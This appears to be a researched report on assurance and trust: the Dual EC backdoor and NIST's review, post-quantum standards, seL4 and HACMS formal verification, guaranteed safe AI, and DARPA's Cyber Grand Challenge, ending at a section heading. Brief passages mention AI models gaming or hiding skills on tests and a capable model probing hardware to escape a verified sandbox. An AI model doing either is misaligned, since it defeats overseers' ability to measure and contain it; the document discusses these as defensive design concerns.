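In September 2013 the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and ProPublica reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* summarises the reports as saying that NSA had used its influence over NIST to put a back door into Dual EC and possibly to weaken other standards. A leaked budget request described a programme costing about $250 million a year whose aims included influencing standards for commercial encryption. In December Reuters reported that NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default in an RSA product. RSA denied knowingly weakening the product.

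This time NIST reacted quickly. In autumn 2013 it advised users to stop using Dual EC and reopened the whole series of generator standards for public comment, according to a timetable in slides by its cryptographer John Kelsey (2015). NIST dropped Dual EC from its draft revision in April 2014 and from the final text in 2015.

### What is known about NSA's intent

NSA designed Dual EC and supplied its points, and has never given a verifiable public account of how it chose them. In October 2004 Kelsey asked Don Johnson, a contractor working on the draft, where *Q* came from. Johnson replied that *Q* was in essence the public key for some random private key. He added that NSA had blocked the idea of generating it another way, and that he could not discuss this in public. Anyone who generates *Q* as Johnson described can easily compute *d*.

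The claim that NSA kept *d* is an inference. Nobody outside the agency has produced the number, and nobody has published proof that NSA used it to read a particular message. NSA may instead have generated the points for its own equipment, thrown *d* away, and wanted the same points in the standard so that the equipment would pass NIST's tests. Michael Wertheimer, NSA's director of research, wrote in a 2015 article that the agency should have dropped the algorithm as soon as outsiders found the possible trapdoor. He called its failure to do so regrettable but didn't say that NSA had planted a trapdoor.

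The innocent explanation is hard to believe. NSA could easily have cleared up the doubt in 2007 by proposing new points. Instead, it kept supporting a slow generator with an unexplained constant while running a programme to influence commercial standards. Most cryptographers conclude that the back door was deliberate, and the evidence supports that conclusion but does not prove it.

If NSA did keep *d*, it presumably thought that no other country could use the back door. Keeping *d* secret was a poor safeguard, because someone else could replace *Q* in a product that used Dual EC. This happened to Juniper, an American maker of network equipment, which used Dual EC in its firewalls with a different *Q*. In 2012 an intruder got into Juniper's source code and replaced that *Q* with another. Juniper didn't discover this until 2015, and in the meantime whoever had chosen the new point could probably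 have decrypted customers' traffic.

### The 2014 review and NSA's two missions

NIST's director asked its outside advisory committee, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to find out how Dual EC had become a NIST standard. The committee recruited a panel of seven experts, including the cryptographer Ron Rivest and the Orange Book veteran and historian Steven Lipner. Each expert wrote a separate report. The committee published its conclusions in July 2014 as *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process*.

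Computerworld reported that the reviewers blamed NIST's lack of expertise in some areas of cryptography and its excessive trust in NSA. In its announcement, NIST acknowledged "several shortcomings and procedural weaknesses" that had allowed the algorithm to be included despite known concerns. The General Accounting Office had feared something similar in 1989. NIST had the legal authority to refuse NSA's proposal, but it had too few specialists to recognize that it should.

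The reviewers wanted NIST to be able to assess NSA's advice and "reject it when warranted", as quoted in Help Net Security's *NIST releases report on cryptography expertise*. They did not recommend breaking off contact. The 2002 act on federal information security requires NIST to consult NSA, which still employs cryptographers whom NIST cannot easily replace. In a follow-up report, NIST (2015) described changes to its procedures, investments and dealings with outsiders. Its final written procedure, from 2016, commits it to giving interested parties the essential information while a standard is still in development. Such a rule would have exposed the missing explanation for *Q*, but it would have helped less if nobody at NIST understood why the explanation mattered.

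In December 2013 another panel, appointed by President Obama, recommended that the government "fully support and not undermine" encryption standards, and that NSA's defensive division become a separate agency. Obama kept the division within NSA, which merged it with its intelligence-gathering side in 2016. The DES tables support the case for keeping attackers and defenders together, since only people who knew a secret attack could have made sure that the tables resisted it. But the same knowledge can be used to design a weakness that outsiders won't notice, and they can't tell from the advice alone which of its missions NSA is serving. Outsiders could check NSA's part in AES by repeating its chip simulations, but they had no way to check where *Q* in Dual EC came from.

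### The post-quantum standards

NIST's next large project tested the repaired process. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that a large enough quantum computer could solve, including the elliptic-curve problem behind Dual EC. Nobody has built one anywhere near that size, but spies can store encrypted messages now and read them once such a machine exists, a tactic known as "harvest now, decrypt later".

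In 2016 NIST invited algorithms that would resist both classical and quantum computers, and the next year it accepted 69 for study. As with AES, outside researchers found many of the weaknesses. In February 2022 Ward Beullens, a researcher at IBM, broke a version of the finalist Rainbow in a weekend on a laptop. That July two researchers in Leuven, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, broke SIKE in about an hour, weeks after NIST had kept it for further study. SIKE had survived almost five years of public scrutiny, which is good evidence of security but not a guarantee.

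NIST published the first three standards in August 2024. Two of them use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA makes digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or released a piece of software. Daniel Bernstein, a cryptographer who had co-designed several competing entries, sued NIST in 2022 for records of its dealings with NSA, and argued that NIST was still hiding NSA's influence. NIST has denied that the standards contain any back door. International teams from academia and industry designed both lattice schemes, and neither contains an unexplained constant like *Q*.

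NSA then adopted NIST's algorithms for national security systems, as it had with AES. In September 2022 it announced the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0), which lists the algorithms these systems must use and allows ML-KEM and ML-DSA only at their highest security levels. NSA originally set a 2035 deadline for completing the change, according to OODA Loop's *NSA sets 2035 post-quantum cryptography deadline; Joint Advisories with CISA and FBI* (2022). New purchases must comply from 1 January 2027, according to Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). Older systems that can't run the new algorithms are to be retired by 2030, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems*.

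In June 2026, Executive Order 14412, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026), gave civilian agencies their deadlines. It covers their most valuable and sensitive systems and excludes national security systems. Agencies must switch to post-quantum methods for agreeing keys by the end of 2030 and for signatures by the end of 2031. Key agreement is more urgent because an attacker can store a message and decrypt it years later, whereas a forger needs a working quantum computer while people still accept the old signature. Under the order's familiar division of labour, NIST provides technical guidance in consultation with NSA and CISA, while the NSA director reports to the president each year on national security systems. A proposed procurement rule would require many contractors to meet NIST's standards by the end of 2030.

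### AI finds new attacks

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, based on work by unreleased versions of its Claude models. One describes a quantum algorithm for some of the mathematical problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Before publication, Anthropic showed the results to the government and to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 researchers.

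The panel's assessment, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), finds no threat to the standards as people use them today. The attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the smallest version of either standard. Older attacks need much less computation and are still infeasible. The new algorithm matters for larger problems. If designers enlarged the algebraic blocks inside the standards, the computation needed for an attack would grow much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. But the standards increase security by using more blocks of the same size, so the speed-up doesn't apply directly.

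CIRG expects improvements to the attack but doesn't know whether they will ever make it practical. It recommends continuing the move to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old systems with far fewer operations. It also wants NIST to standardise algorithms that use more varied mathematics, even if they are less efficient. Anthropic's other papers strengthened the case for one such family, algorithms based on lattices without the extra algebraic structure that makes ML-KEM and ML-DSA fast.

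Two days later the National Cyber Director's office, NSA and CISA issued a joint statement. In the text NSA published, they wrote that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography in use. They added that these advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", but that industry and government should upgrade quickly. NIST, which wrote the standards, did not sign. In a separate release the same day, NSA called the discoveries and quantum computing together a "significant threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The two phrases are compatible, since the first is about the present and the second includes future quantum computers, but each on its own gives a different impression of the danger.

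The agencies did not identify the discoveries. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, could not establish whether the warning referred to Anthropic's work, and noted that NSA referred to "companies" in the plural and left the lattice standards unchanged in its guidance. CIRG mentions separate attacks that are designed for ordinary computers, target structured lattices and draw on a mathematical result from OpenAI. Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, reports that eight technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, backed the faster transition.

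NSA was again asking people to change their encryption without telling them everything it knew. This request is easier to trust than Dual EC was, because the recommended algorithms came from an open competition, NSA requires them for protecting American secrets, and CIRG independently gave much the same advice and explained its reasoning. Readers still can't judge how urgent the undisclosed findings are.

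### What AI testers can copy

Several of NIST's methods would suit tests of AI models. CAISI could invite competing designs for a test, publish them, and encourage outsiders to find faults, such as ways for a model to score well without the skill being tested or to hide a skill it has. It could also ask outside experts to write individual reports on how it reached its decisions, and publish them, as NIST did in 2014. If a test is secret, the government can give the reviewers security clearances. The 2014 reviewers' main lesson also applies. If CAISI depends on NSA for advice on hacking abilities, it needs staff who can tell when the advice is wrong.

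Full publication suited AES but doesn't suit tests of AI models. Publishing AES doesn't weaken it, because its security depends on the key, which users can change whenever they like. In a test of an AI model, the questions need protection. Developers train models on huge collections of text, and published questions and answers are likely to end up in them, even if nobody intends it. A model may then score well because it remembers the answers. Secrecy is therefore a weaker ground for suspicion in an AI test than it was in the choice of *Q*, and NSA has a legitimate reason, beyond the usual ones, to keep the questions in its classified test of frontier models private.

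Outsiders still have to trust whoever holds the questions, though cryptography can partly remedy this. Before testing begins, an agency could publish its method, a few sample questions and a digital fingerprint of the full set, a short number that would change if anyone altered a word. When the agency retired the questions, it could release them so that anyone could check them against the fingerprint. This would expose a tester who had swapped questions to favour or harm a company, but outsiders would not be able to spot a badly designed test until after the government had acted on the results.

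## DARPA and formally verified software, 2012–2026

A machine-checked proof lets outsiders confirm a claim about a program without trusting whoever wrote the program or the proof. For decades such proofs took more labour than almost any customer would pay for, and even the Orange Book's A1 class required a proof only of the design, not the code. On 29 July 2009 researchers at NICTA, an Australian research centre, finished a proof about the code of seL4, an operating system kernel. The proof helped persuade DARPA that mathematics might now protect real vehicles from hackers, and in 2012 the agency began a programme to test this.

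### The seL4 proof

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, so an attacker who takes it over controls every program on the machine. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code and almost certainly contain thousands of bugs, according to *seL4* (Heiser, 2026), an overview of the seL4 kernel by one of its creators. seL4 is a *microkernel* of roughly 10,000 lines. It keeps programs apart in memory, passes messages between them, and checks that each program has permission for what it tries to do. File systems, network software and most other services run outside the kernel as ordinary programs, where a fault does less damage.

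Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) described the seL4 kernel at three levels of detail. The specification defines what each kernel operation must do, but not how. A more detailed design defines the data structures and algorithms, and the C code is what runs. The team loaded all three into Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a proof). They then proved that the design *refines* the specification and the code refines the design. One description refines another if it can do only what the other allows.

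As a toy example, suppose the specification states that the kernel keeps a set of programs waiting for the processor and, when the processor is free, removes any one of them and runs it. The C code keeps these programs in a list, where each entry holds the memory address of the next, and always takes the first. The list and the set match if they have the same members and the list has no duplicates. The team would have to prove that if the list and the set match before a removal, they match afterwards. If a programmer forgot to update the stored address of the first entry, the removed program would still be on the list but not in the set, so the proof would fail.

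In general, let σ be a state of the specification, *s* a state of the code, and *R* the relation that makes them match. For every operation, the team had to prove the following:

If *R*(σ, *s*) holds and the code can move from *s* to *s*′, then the specification allows a move from σ to some σ′ for which *R*(σ′, *s*′) holds.

If the two match when the kernel starts, they match after every later step. This holds even if programs running on the kernel are malicious, because the proof does not depend on how programs behave.

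The team spent most of its effort proving more than 150 facts that must always stay true, such as that no two kernel objects overlap in memory. Together with the refinement theorems, these facts imply that the kernel never crashes, enters an infinite loop, or suffers a buffer overflow, a common flaw in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data.

| Part of the work in 2009 | Lines | Person-years |
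|---|---|---|
| Specification | 4,900 | 0.3 |
| Prototype in Haskell, then C code | 5,700 and 8,700 | 2.2 |
| Detailed design, translated from the prototype by a program | 13,000 | 0.25 |
| Proof | 200,000 | 20, including 9 on reusable tools and libraries |

The verifiers found 144 defects in the C code. Students who used the kernel and programmers who adapted it to another processor had found only 16 before verification of the code began in earnest. The team thought a second kernel of the same kind would take about 8 person-years, including the proof.

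They also compared their costs with those of an evaluation at a high Common Criteria level, but the group has published two different figures for the evaluation. The 2009 paper gives $10,000 per line of code, or $87 million for seL4, while a web page of the research group, Trustworthy Systems, gives $1,000 per line, or $8.7 million. The page puts the whole project at about 25 person-years. If a person-year costs $200,000, the project cost $5 million, which is less than either figure, though the saving is much smaller against the lower one.

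The method works best on small programs. Heiser reports that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification ten times as long would take about a hundred times the work. Splitting a system into independent modules helps, but a microkernel is hard to split this way because its parts depend heavily on one another.

### What the proof assumes

The 2009 proof assumed that the hardware, the compiler and about 1,200 lines of start-up code were correct. The team later removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors, using a tool that proves that the machine code matches the C code. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the remaining assumptions, including that about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on ARM processors are correct and that devices that write directly to memory behave properly. A faulty network card that does so could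 overwrite the kernel unless other hardware or a verified driver prevents it. The proof that secrets don't leak also leaves out timing, so the time an operation takes might still reveal something about one program's data to another.

The specification can be wrong. The 2009 paper concedes that a cynic could say the proof only shows that the code has the same bugs as the specification. To address this, the team also proved properties of the specification. If a system's designer sets the permissions correctly, no program can alter data without permission or gain permissions beyond those the designer allowed for. People still have to decide whether these are the properties they want.

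Independent testing of CompCert, a verified C compiler from the French institute INRIA, indicates where bugs survive a proof. In 2011 John Regehr, a programming language researcher, reported using randomly generated programs to find 325 bugs in C compilers. The few in CompCert were in a part that nobody had verified yet and in its model of the hardware. Six years of processor time found no case where the verified part translated a program incorrectly, though every other compiler he tested had such errors.

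### Why testing is weaker

Testing gives a different kind of evidence. Suppose a program fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance that *n* trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* successes, a tester can rule out with 95 percent confidence any *p* that would make this chance smaller than 5 percent. The largest *p* that survives satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

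For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Three hundred trials without a failure show that the failure rate is probably below 1 percent. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million trials, all without a failure.

This bound holds only if later use resembles the tests, and attackers make sure it doesn't. For example, a program might take a 64-bit number and open a door for the right value and exactly one wrong value. A tester trying a million random values a second would need more than 500,000 years to make as many tries as there are possible values. The program's measured failure rate would be very low, but an attacker who read the code could find the wrong value in an afternoon. An attempt to prove that only the right value opens the door would fail and reveal the flaw.

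### HACMS

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) aimed to build vehicle software without the flaws that hackers usually exploit. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, who ran the programme for DARPA, write in *The HACMS program* (2017) that seL4 and CompCert were crucial to the decision to fund it. Researchers had already shown the need in 2011, when they took over a car in several ways without touching it, including with a music file that played normally on a PC but exploited a buffer overflow in the car's CD player.

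Each team had an open vehicle for experiments and a restricted one where its industrial partner would apply whatever worked. The Air Team experimented on a small commercial quadcopter and then moved to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself or carry up to two pilots. Besides Boeing, the team included NICTA, Rockwell Collins, the software company Galois and the University of Minnesota. Andronick (2019), who helped lead the seL4 work, writes that other partners included several more universities and an Army vehicle research centre, whose self-driving truck was one of the vehicles.

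DARPA also hired a red team of professional attackers. The team had complete documentation and source code, and six weeks for each assessment. It had to attack remotely, because a remote attack can hit many vehicles at once. Physical tampering, faulty hardware and radio jamming were out of scope.

At the start, the red team broke into every vehicle. They connected to the quadcopter in flight, commanded it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the quadcopter themselves. In 2013 they gained enough control over the Little Bird to crash it or send it anywhere they liked, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018).

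In Phase 1, the Air Team replaced most of the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of what DARPA called high-assurance code. Galois wrote much of it in Ivory, a new language that rules out memory errors such as buffer overflows. The team proved that the quadcopter ignores malformed or unauthenticated messages and eventually acts on every valid message it receives. GPS waypoint navigation, which the old software had, was still only about four-fifths complete. The red team had not broken in after six weeks.

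**Phase 2.** Few manufacturers can replace all of a vehicle's software, so the Air Team added an ordinary Linux system to run a camera. seL4 kept Linux apart from the code that handled flight commands. The red team again failed to break in from outside. DARPA then gave the red team administrator rights inside Linux, as if they had already captured it, so they could run any code there. They broke the camera software while the quadcopter was flying but could not get out of the Linux partition or disturb the flight. Boeing arranged the Little Bird's software in a similar way, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

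In Phase 3, the team added a verified program that keeps the aircraft inside a permitted area even if other software fails. The team also considered attackers with inside help, such as a corrupt mechanic or a camera with malware already installed. In February 2017, the Little Bird flew autonomously around the hills near Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot aboard, while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. The attack compromised some subsystems, but the pilot never had to touch the controls.

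Three failed assessments are weak statistical evidence, since a red team with a 60 percent chance of success each time would still fail three times in a row about 6 percent of the time. The assessments are more useful as a check on the proofs' assumptions, because people with the source code and a strong motive spent weeks looking for something the mathematicians had overlooked. In its final report on this work, the Air Force Research Laboratory (2017) describes the red team's task as making sure that the builders defended against realistic attacks.

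Klein, Andronick and colleagues state that most of the software on the HACMS helicopter had no complete proof. Ivory guarantees that a program won't crash or corrupt memory, but not that it steers correctly. The argument from the kernel's proofs to the safety of the whole aircraft was partly informal, but it was still a good one because the architecture made it short. Only one small component held the encryption keys and could pass commands to the flight computer, and seL4 prevented everything else from bypassing it.

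Fisher and colleagues give no total cost for the programme. Klein, Andronick and colleagues claim that developers can now build systems of this kind on seL4 for less than traditional testing would cost. They are not neutral, and the claim is plausible mainly because somebody else has already paid for the kernel's proof. However, Boeing's own engineers, rather than verification researchers, did most of the work on the Little Bird, which is a strong point in the claim's favour.

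### What was adopted

Fisher and colleagues hoped that the armed forces would start to require proofs in their contracts, and that companies would then learn the techniques and use them in civilian products such as insulin pumps. In the final phase, DARPA's teams studied how to use the tools in ground robots, ship controls, weapons and satellites. The defence authorisation act for 2019 ordered the Pentagon to study the methods of HACMS (Fisher, *Formal Methods at Scale*), but this was not an order to buy them.

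seL4 did find users. Heiser reports that it runs in systems used for national security, in an aircraft communication system, and in electric cars from the Chinese company NIO, beginning with the Onvo L60 in 2024. NIO counts more than 600,000 vehicles with its SkyOS software, but that figure includes versions without seL4. At the hacker conference DEF CON in 2021, DARPA invited visitors to take over a drone protected by seL4, and nobody managed it. Many other uses are secret, so nobody outside can give a reliable total.

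Nearly all ordinary software still has no such proof, partly because few people have the skills to produce one. A 2006 study counted fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods worldwide. seL4 is also hard to use because it comes without a file system, networking or device drivers. Heiser admits that most of the successful products built on it came from companies that worked closely with its creators or hired several graduates of their university. Speed is not the main reason, since seL4 passes a message in 227 processor cycles, against 206 for a comparable unverified kernel.

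Companies also have little reason to pay for formal verification. Their customers rarely ask for proofs, and makers of faulty software have seldom had to compensate the victims. Honeywell faced much the same problem with its A1 systems. Cheaper tools that prove less have spread further. By 2015 Facebook was running an analyser called Infer on its programmers' code changes. It usually took under ten minutes but could rule out only a few kinds of bug.

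Proofs also need maintenance, because a change to the code can break them. Andronick (2019) points out in *A Million Lines of Proof About a Moving Target* that seL4 has a collection of proofs, which cover different properties and versions of the kernel. In 2024 the proofs covered 18 of the kernel's 32 configurations, according to slides from the seL4 Foundation. They still apply only to a single processor core, although most computers now have several.

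DARPA's PROVERS programme tries to make this work less dependent on experts. Collins Aerospace leads one of its teams, INSPECTA, which includes Proofcraft, a company that verifies seL4. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2025 Abstracts* (2025), Proofcraft's Gerwin Klein reports that the share of ARM platforms with a verified seL4 rose from 13 to 90 percent in a year, and that developers adapted the kernel to one new platform without help from proof engineers. TRACTOR, another DARPA programme, has a less demanding goal. It pays for tools that translate old C code into Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors.

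### Letting AI write the proofs

Language models are unreliable, but this matters less for proofs than for almost anything else they might write, because a proof assistant can check whether a proof is correct, whoever wrote it. The proof doesn't even have to be readable. If models could write most of the 200,000 lines of proof for a kernel like seL4, the largest item in the table above would shrink to the cost of computing time.

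Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, asked language models to write a program and a proof for each of thousands of formal specifications. Without special training, the models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, a language whose tools fill in much of the proof automatically, but on only 27 percent in Lean, where the author has to supply more of the argument. The tasks were mostly small programs, so they didn't test how well the models would handle a kernel whose parts all depend on one another. Models have improved a good deal since then.

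The specification is harder to delegate. Suppose a model has to prove that a login page never shows a record to someone without the right password. A page that never shows any record to anyone satisfies this requirement. A person has to notice that the specification should also require the page to let the owner in. Proofs leave much less code to audit, but CRA's *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs* (2018) warns that people can still make serious mistakes in the audit. If the same model writes the program, the proof and the specification, a careless reviewer may approve a correct proof of something useless.

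In *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, the blogger astrangeattractor expects AI to lower the cost of specifications and proofs, but also expects large projects to remain difficult and organisations to adopt verified code slowly.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proofs about AI systems themselves. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, named this idea and gave its best-known statement in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They argue that testing is not enough for a highly capable system, because testers can't try every situation that matters and a failure may be catastrophic.

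Their proposal has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the outside world. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification in that world model. The guarantee may be a probability. If *M* is a set of possible world models and ε is the highest acceptable risk, one form of the guarantee is:

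For every *m* in *M*, the probability under *m* that the AI violates the specification is at most ε.

The AI can remain a black box, because a verified gatekeeper could check each action it proposes and hand control to a simpler, safer program whenever the check fails. In 2024 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which is modelled partly on DARPA, put £59 million into a programme led by Dalrymple to develop the approach.

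All three parts of the proposal have drawn objections. Nobody has a specification of harm that would cover a general-purpose assistant. According to the National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025), even ordinary software often has written requirements too vague to guarantee what the customer expects, and many engineers find formal requirements difficult to write. "Don't help anyone build a weapon" is much vaguer than a rule about who may read a file, and the same chemistry lesson may help a student or someone planning a poisoning.

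The world model is no easier. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that a proof is about symbols and applies to the physical world only as far as the model is accurate. Proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless, for example, would require a model of what it does in a human body, and biologists have none precise enough. HACMS largely avoided this difficulty because its central claims were about messages and memory inside a computer, which engineers had designed to behave simply.

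The neural network is also hard to verify. A typical unit in a simple network adds up its inputs. If the sum is negative, the unit outputs zero; otherwise it outputs the sum. A network with *n* such units therefore has up to 2ⁿ patterns of active and inactive units, and the verifier may have to check each one separately. For 300 units, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) still proved properties of networks of that size, built for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, with a method that eliminates most patterns in bulk. Language models have billions of adjustable numbers, and the National Academies' committee notes that approaches like this one can have difficulty with large networks.

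Better algorithms would help only with the last objection. Much of the work on verifying neural networks proves that small changes to a particular input, such as the pixels of a photograph, won't change the network's answer. That is useful for a system that recognises road signs, but not for checking whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice.

Defenders of guaranteed safety reply that a guarantee doesn't need an exact model of everything. The model can be deliberately pessimistic, and the specification can cover a single job. Self-driving cars are a good example. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed rules under which a car would never cause a crash, including one for the gap to the car in front. In a simplified version, both cars travel at speed *v*. The car in front may brake suddenly at a rate *b*₁, and the car behind reacts after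 *t* seconds and brakes at a lower rate *b*₂. The car behind will not hit the one in front if the gap is at least

*vt* + *v*²/(2*b*₂) − *v*²/(2*b*₁).

If both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, the following car takes one second to react, and the front and following cars brake at 8 and 4 metres per second squared, the gap must be about 86 metres. The rule does not require predicting the other driver's intentions. But if wet leaves cut the following car's braking to 2 metres per second squared, it needs about 199 metres, and at 86 it may crash although the proof is correct. The rule also assumes that the car measures the gap accurately. If a neural network estimates the distance from camera images and classifies a white lorry as sky, the proof does not cover that error.

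This reply works for narrow jobs with clear physical limits, which may include controlling some of the most dangerous machinery that AI will run. It is much weaker for a general-purpose assistant, because a pessimistic specification would forbid most of what people want the assistant to do.

Progress on proofs about language models has been modest. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny models of the type behind chatbots to pick the largest number in a short list, then proved lower limits on the models' accuracy. Understanding how a model worked allowed shorter proofs, but small unexplained errors accumulated and weakened the results. Proving that a frontier model avoids some kind of harm would be far harder, because nobody can yet express that claim as a theorem.

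### Verifying the software around a model

The camera system on the Little Bird is a better precedent for AI than the seL4 proof itself. The engineers proved properties of the barrier around the captured Linux system without knowing or trying to predict what that system would do. An AI model could run in the same kind of partition, with no permission to reach the internet, other users' files or the program that logs its actions. The kernel's proof doesn't depend on what the model computes or how capable it is, so long as the proof's assumptions hold.

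Those assumptions don't yet hold for the computers that run large models. These computers have many processor cores, and their graphics chips read and write memory directly, so developers would need additional hardware protection and a good deal of verification that nobody has finished. A capable model might also look for weaknesses in the hardware, which the proof assumes works correctly. These are ordinary engineering problems, though, and people know how to write the specifications. DARPA could pay for this work much as it paid for HACMS.

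The barrier can't check whether data sent through a permitted channel is true or harmless. If attackers took over the camera software on the Little Bird, they could still send false images to the mission computer, so that computer had to check everything it received. It expected simple data in a fixed format. A language model, by contrast, sends advice, computer code and arguments to people who asked for them, and a verified kernel will deliver them correctly even if the advice is dangerous.

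## DARPA's competitions in automated hacking and repair, 2013–2025

HACMS covered only a few vehicles, and nearly everyone else still ran software with flaws that hackers could exploit. In 2013 DARPA announced the Cyber Grand Challenge, which offered a first prize of $2 million for a machine that could find and repair flaws in unfamiliar programs without human help. DARPA called such a machine a *cyber reasoning system*. More than 100 teams registered, according to a USENIX article (2018).

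DARPA mainly wanted software flaws to be found and fixed faster. Analysts estimated that a flaw stayed open for ten months on average (DARPA, 2016). The Heartbleed flaw had been in web servers for almost two and a half years.

### How the Cyber Grand Challenge worked

DARPA borrowed the format of *capture the flag*, a game in which teams of hackers run the same flawed programs, defend their own copies and attack everyone else's. The organisers wrote new, deliberately flawed programs for the contest. The machines received only the *binaries*, the code that a processor runs, without the more readable source code that programmers write.

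The programs ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA made for the contest. DECREE provided only seven kinds of service to programs, such as sending data or getting more memory, compared with several hundred on Linux, and programs couldn't store files. In *Cyber Grand Shellphish*, Team Shellphish (2017), finalists from the University of California, Santa Barbara, credited this simplicity more than anything else with making the contest possible.

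A flaw counted only if a machine could demonstrate it, and the final accepted two kinds of demonstration. In the first, the attacking machine had to crash the program with agreed values in two of the processor's registers, including the one that holds the address of the next instruction. An attacker who controls that address can often run their own code. In the second, the attacking machine had to read four consecutive bytes from a secret area of memory whose contents changed each time the program started. One team sometimes guessed the bytes, and was right once.

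A simple program can check either result. *House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018), the organisers' article on the scoring, explains that the machines would submit far too much for people to judge, so no part of the score could depend on expert opinion.

The organisers also had to stop teams from winning with useless repairs, since a program that does nothing is perfectly secure. The author of each program therefore supplied software that could generate thousands of tests of its normal functions. In every round, a team's score for each program was

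availability × security × evaluation.

Availability ran from 0 to 100 and dropped if a patch broke functions or made the program slow or large. Security was 2 if no rival had successfully attacked the team's copy in that round, and 1 otherwise. Evaluation was 1 plus the fraction of rivals whose copies the team had attacked successfully. The three were multiplied, so the maximum score was 100 × 2 × 2 = 400. Installing a patch reduced availability to zero for one round, and rivals could download the patched program and look for remaining flaws.

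Suppose a program stays in play for ten rounds and a team never attacks anyone through it, so evaluation is always 1. The team earns 100 × 2 × 1 = 200 points a round for an untouched copy that nobody attacks. If the team submits a patch in round 2, it scores nothing in round 3, and the patch runs from round 4. A good patch leaves availability at 100, but a careless one that stops attacks while slowing the program enough to cut availability to 60 earns the team 60 × 2 × 1 = 120 points a round.

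| The team's choice | Total if nobody attacks | Total if a rival's attack works from round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 2,000 | 1,300 |
| Good patch | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Careless patch | 1,240 | 1,240 |

The careless patch scores worse than no patch even if a rival attacks successfully in every round from the fourth onward, because a successful attack only halves the score. A good patch also loses points if the attack never happens.

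### The 2016 final

Seven machines competed in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, playing 96 rounds with no outside connection. Mayhem, from the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won with 270,042 points. Xandra, from TECHx, came second with 262,036 and won $1 million, and Shellphish's Mechanical Phish came third with 254,452 and won $750,000.

The organisers had planted flaws in all 82 sets of programs, but the machines demonstrated flaws in only 20. Mechanical Phish successfully attacked 15 sets, more than any rival. It had found exploitable crashes in over 40 programs, but software bugs and scheduling problems kept it from turning most of them into attacks. It also produced patches for 78 of the 82 sets, then withdrew 17 of them because ten broke the program and seven slowed it too much.

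Shellphish had expected rivals to break about 70 percent of the programs, so its machine patched everything it could. The team estimated that the lost rounds reduced its score by about 17,000 points. Its members later recalculated the game under other strategies and found that patching a program only after attacking it would have won. A team that connected its machine and then did nothing would have scored 255,678 points and come third. These recalculations are rough, since rivals might have played differently, but Mayhem's result lends them some support. Mayhem won even though it had patched only ten programs and was offline for most of the second half.

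In the qualifying round, the organisers had tested every submitted program against their own attacks, and a team that did nothing scored zero. They dropped those attacks from the final because they expected teams to keep changing their patches in response to each other. Price and colleagues concede that keeping the attacks might have encouraged more defence. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) warns, citing the idle team, that reducing security to one number can reward bad strategies.

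Competitors found other gaps too. Because the programs were tiny, almost any repair would add a large percentage to their size or running time, so the organisers had padded each program with a document and a pointless calculation on it. Some teams removed the padding and used the space and time they saved for the kind of general defences that the scoring was meant to discourage. One team added an obvious flaw that rivals could exploit on their own test machines but not on the contest's hardware, and several rivals wasted attacks on it.

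Mayhem then entered the capture-the-flag contest for human teams at DEF CON. Mike Walker, who ran the Cyber Grand Challenge for DARPA, predicted that it would finish last, and it did. LegitBS (2016), the group that ran the contest, reported final scores of 72,047 for Mayhem, 73,368 for the team just above it and 113,555 for the winner. It added that Mayhem had been ahead of human teams several times during the contest. The organisers had changed their usual game drastically that year, so the result is weak evidence of how Mayhem would have done on ordinary software.

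### The AI Cyber Challenge

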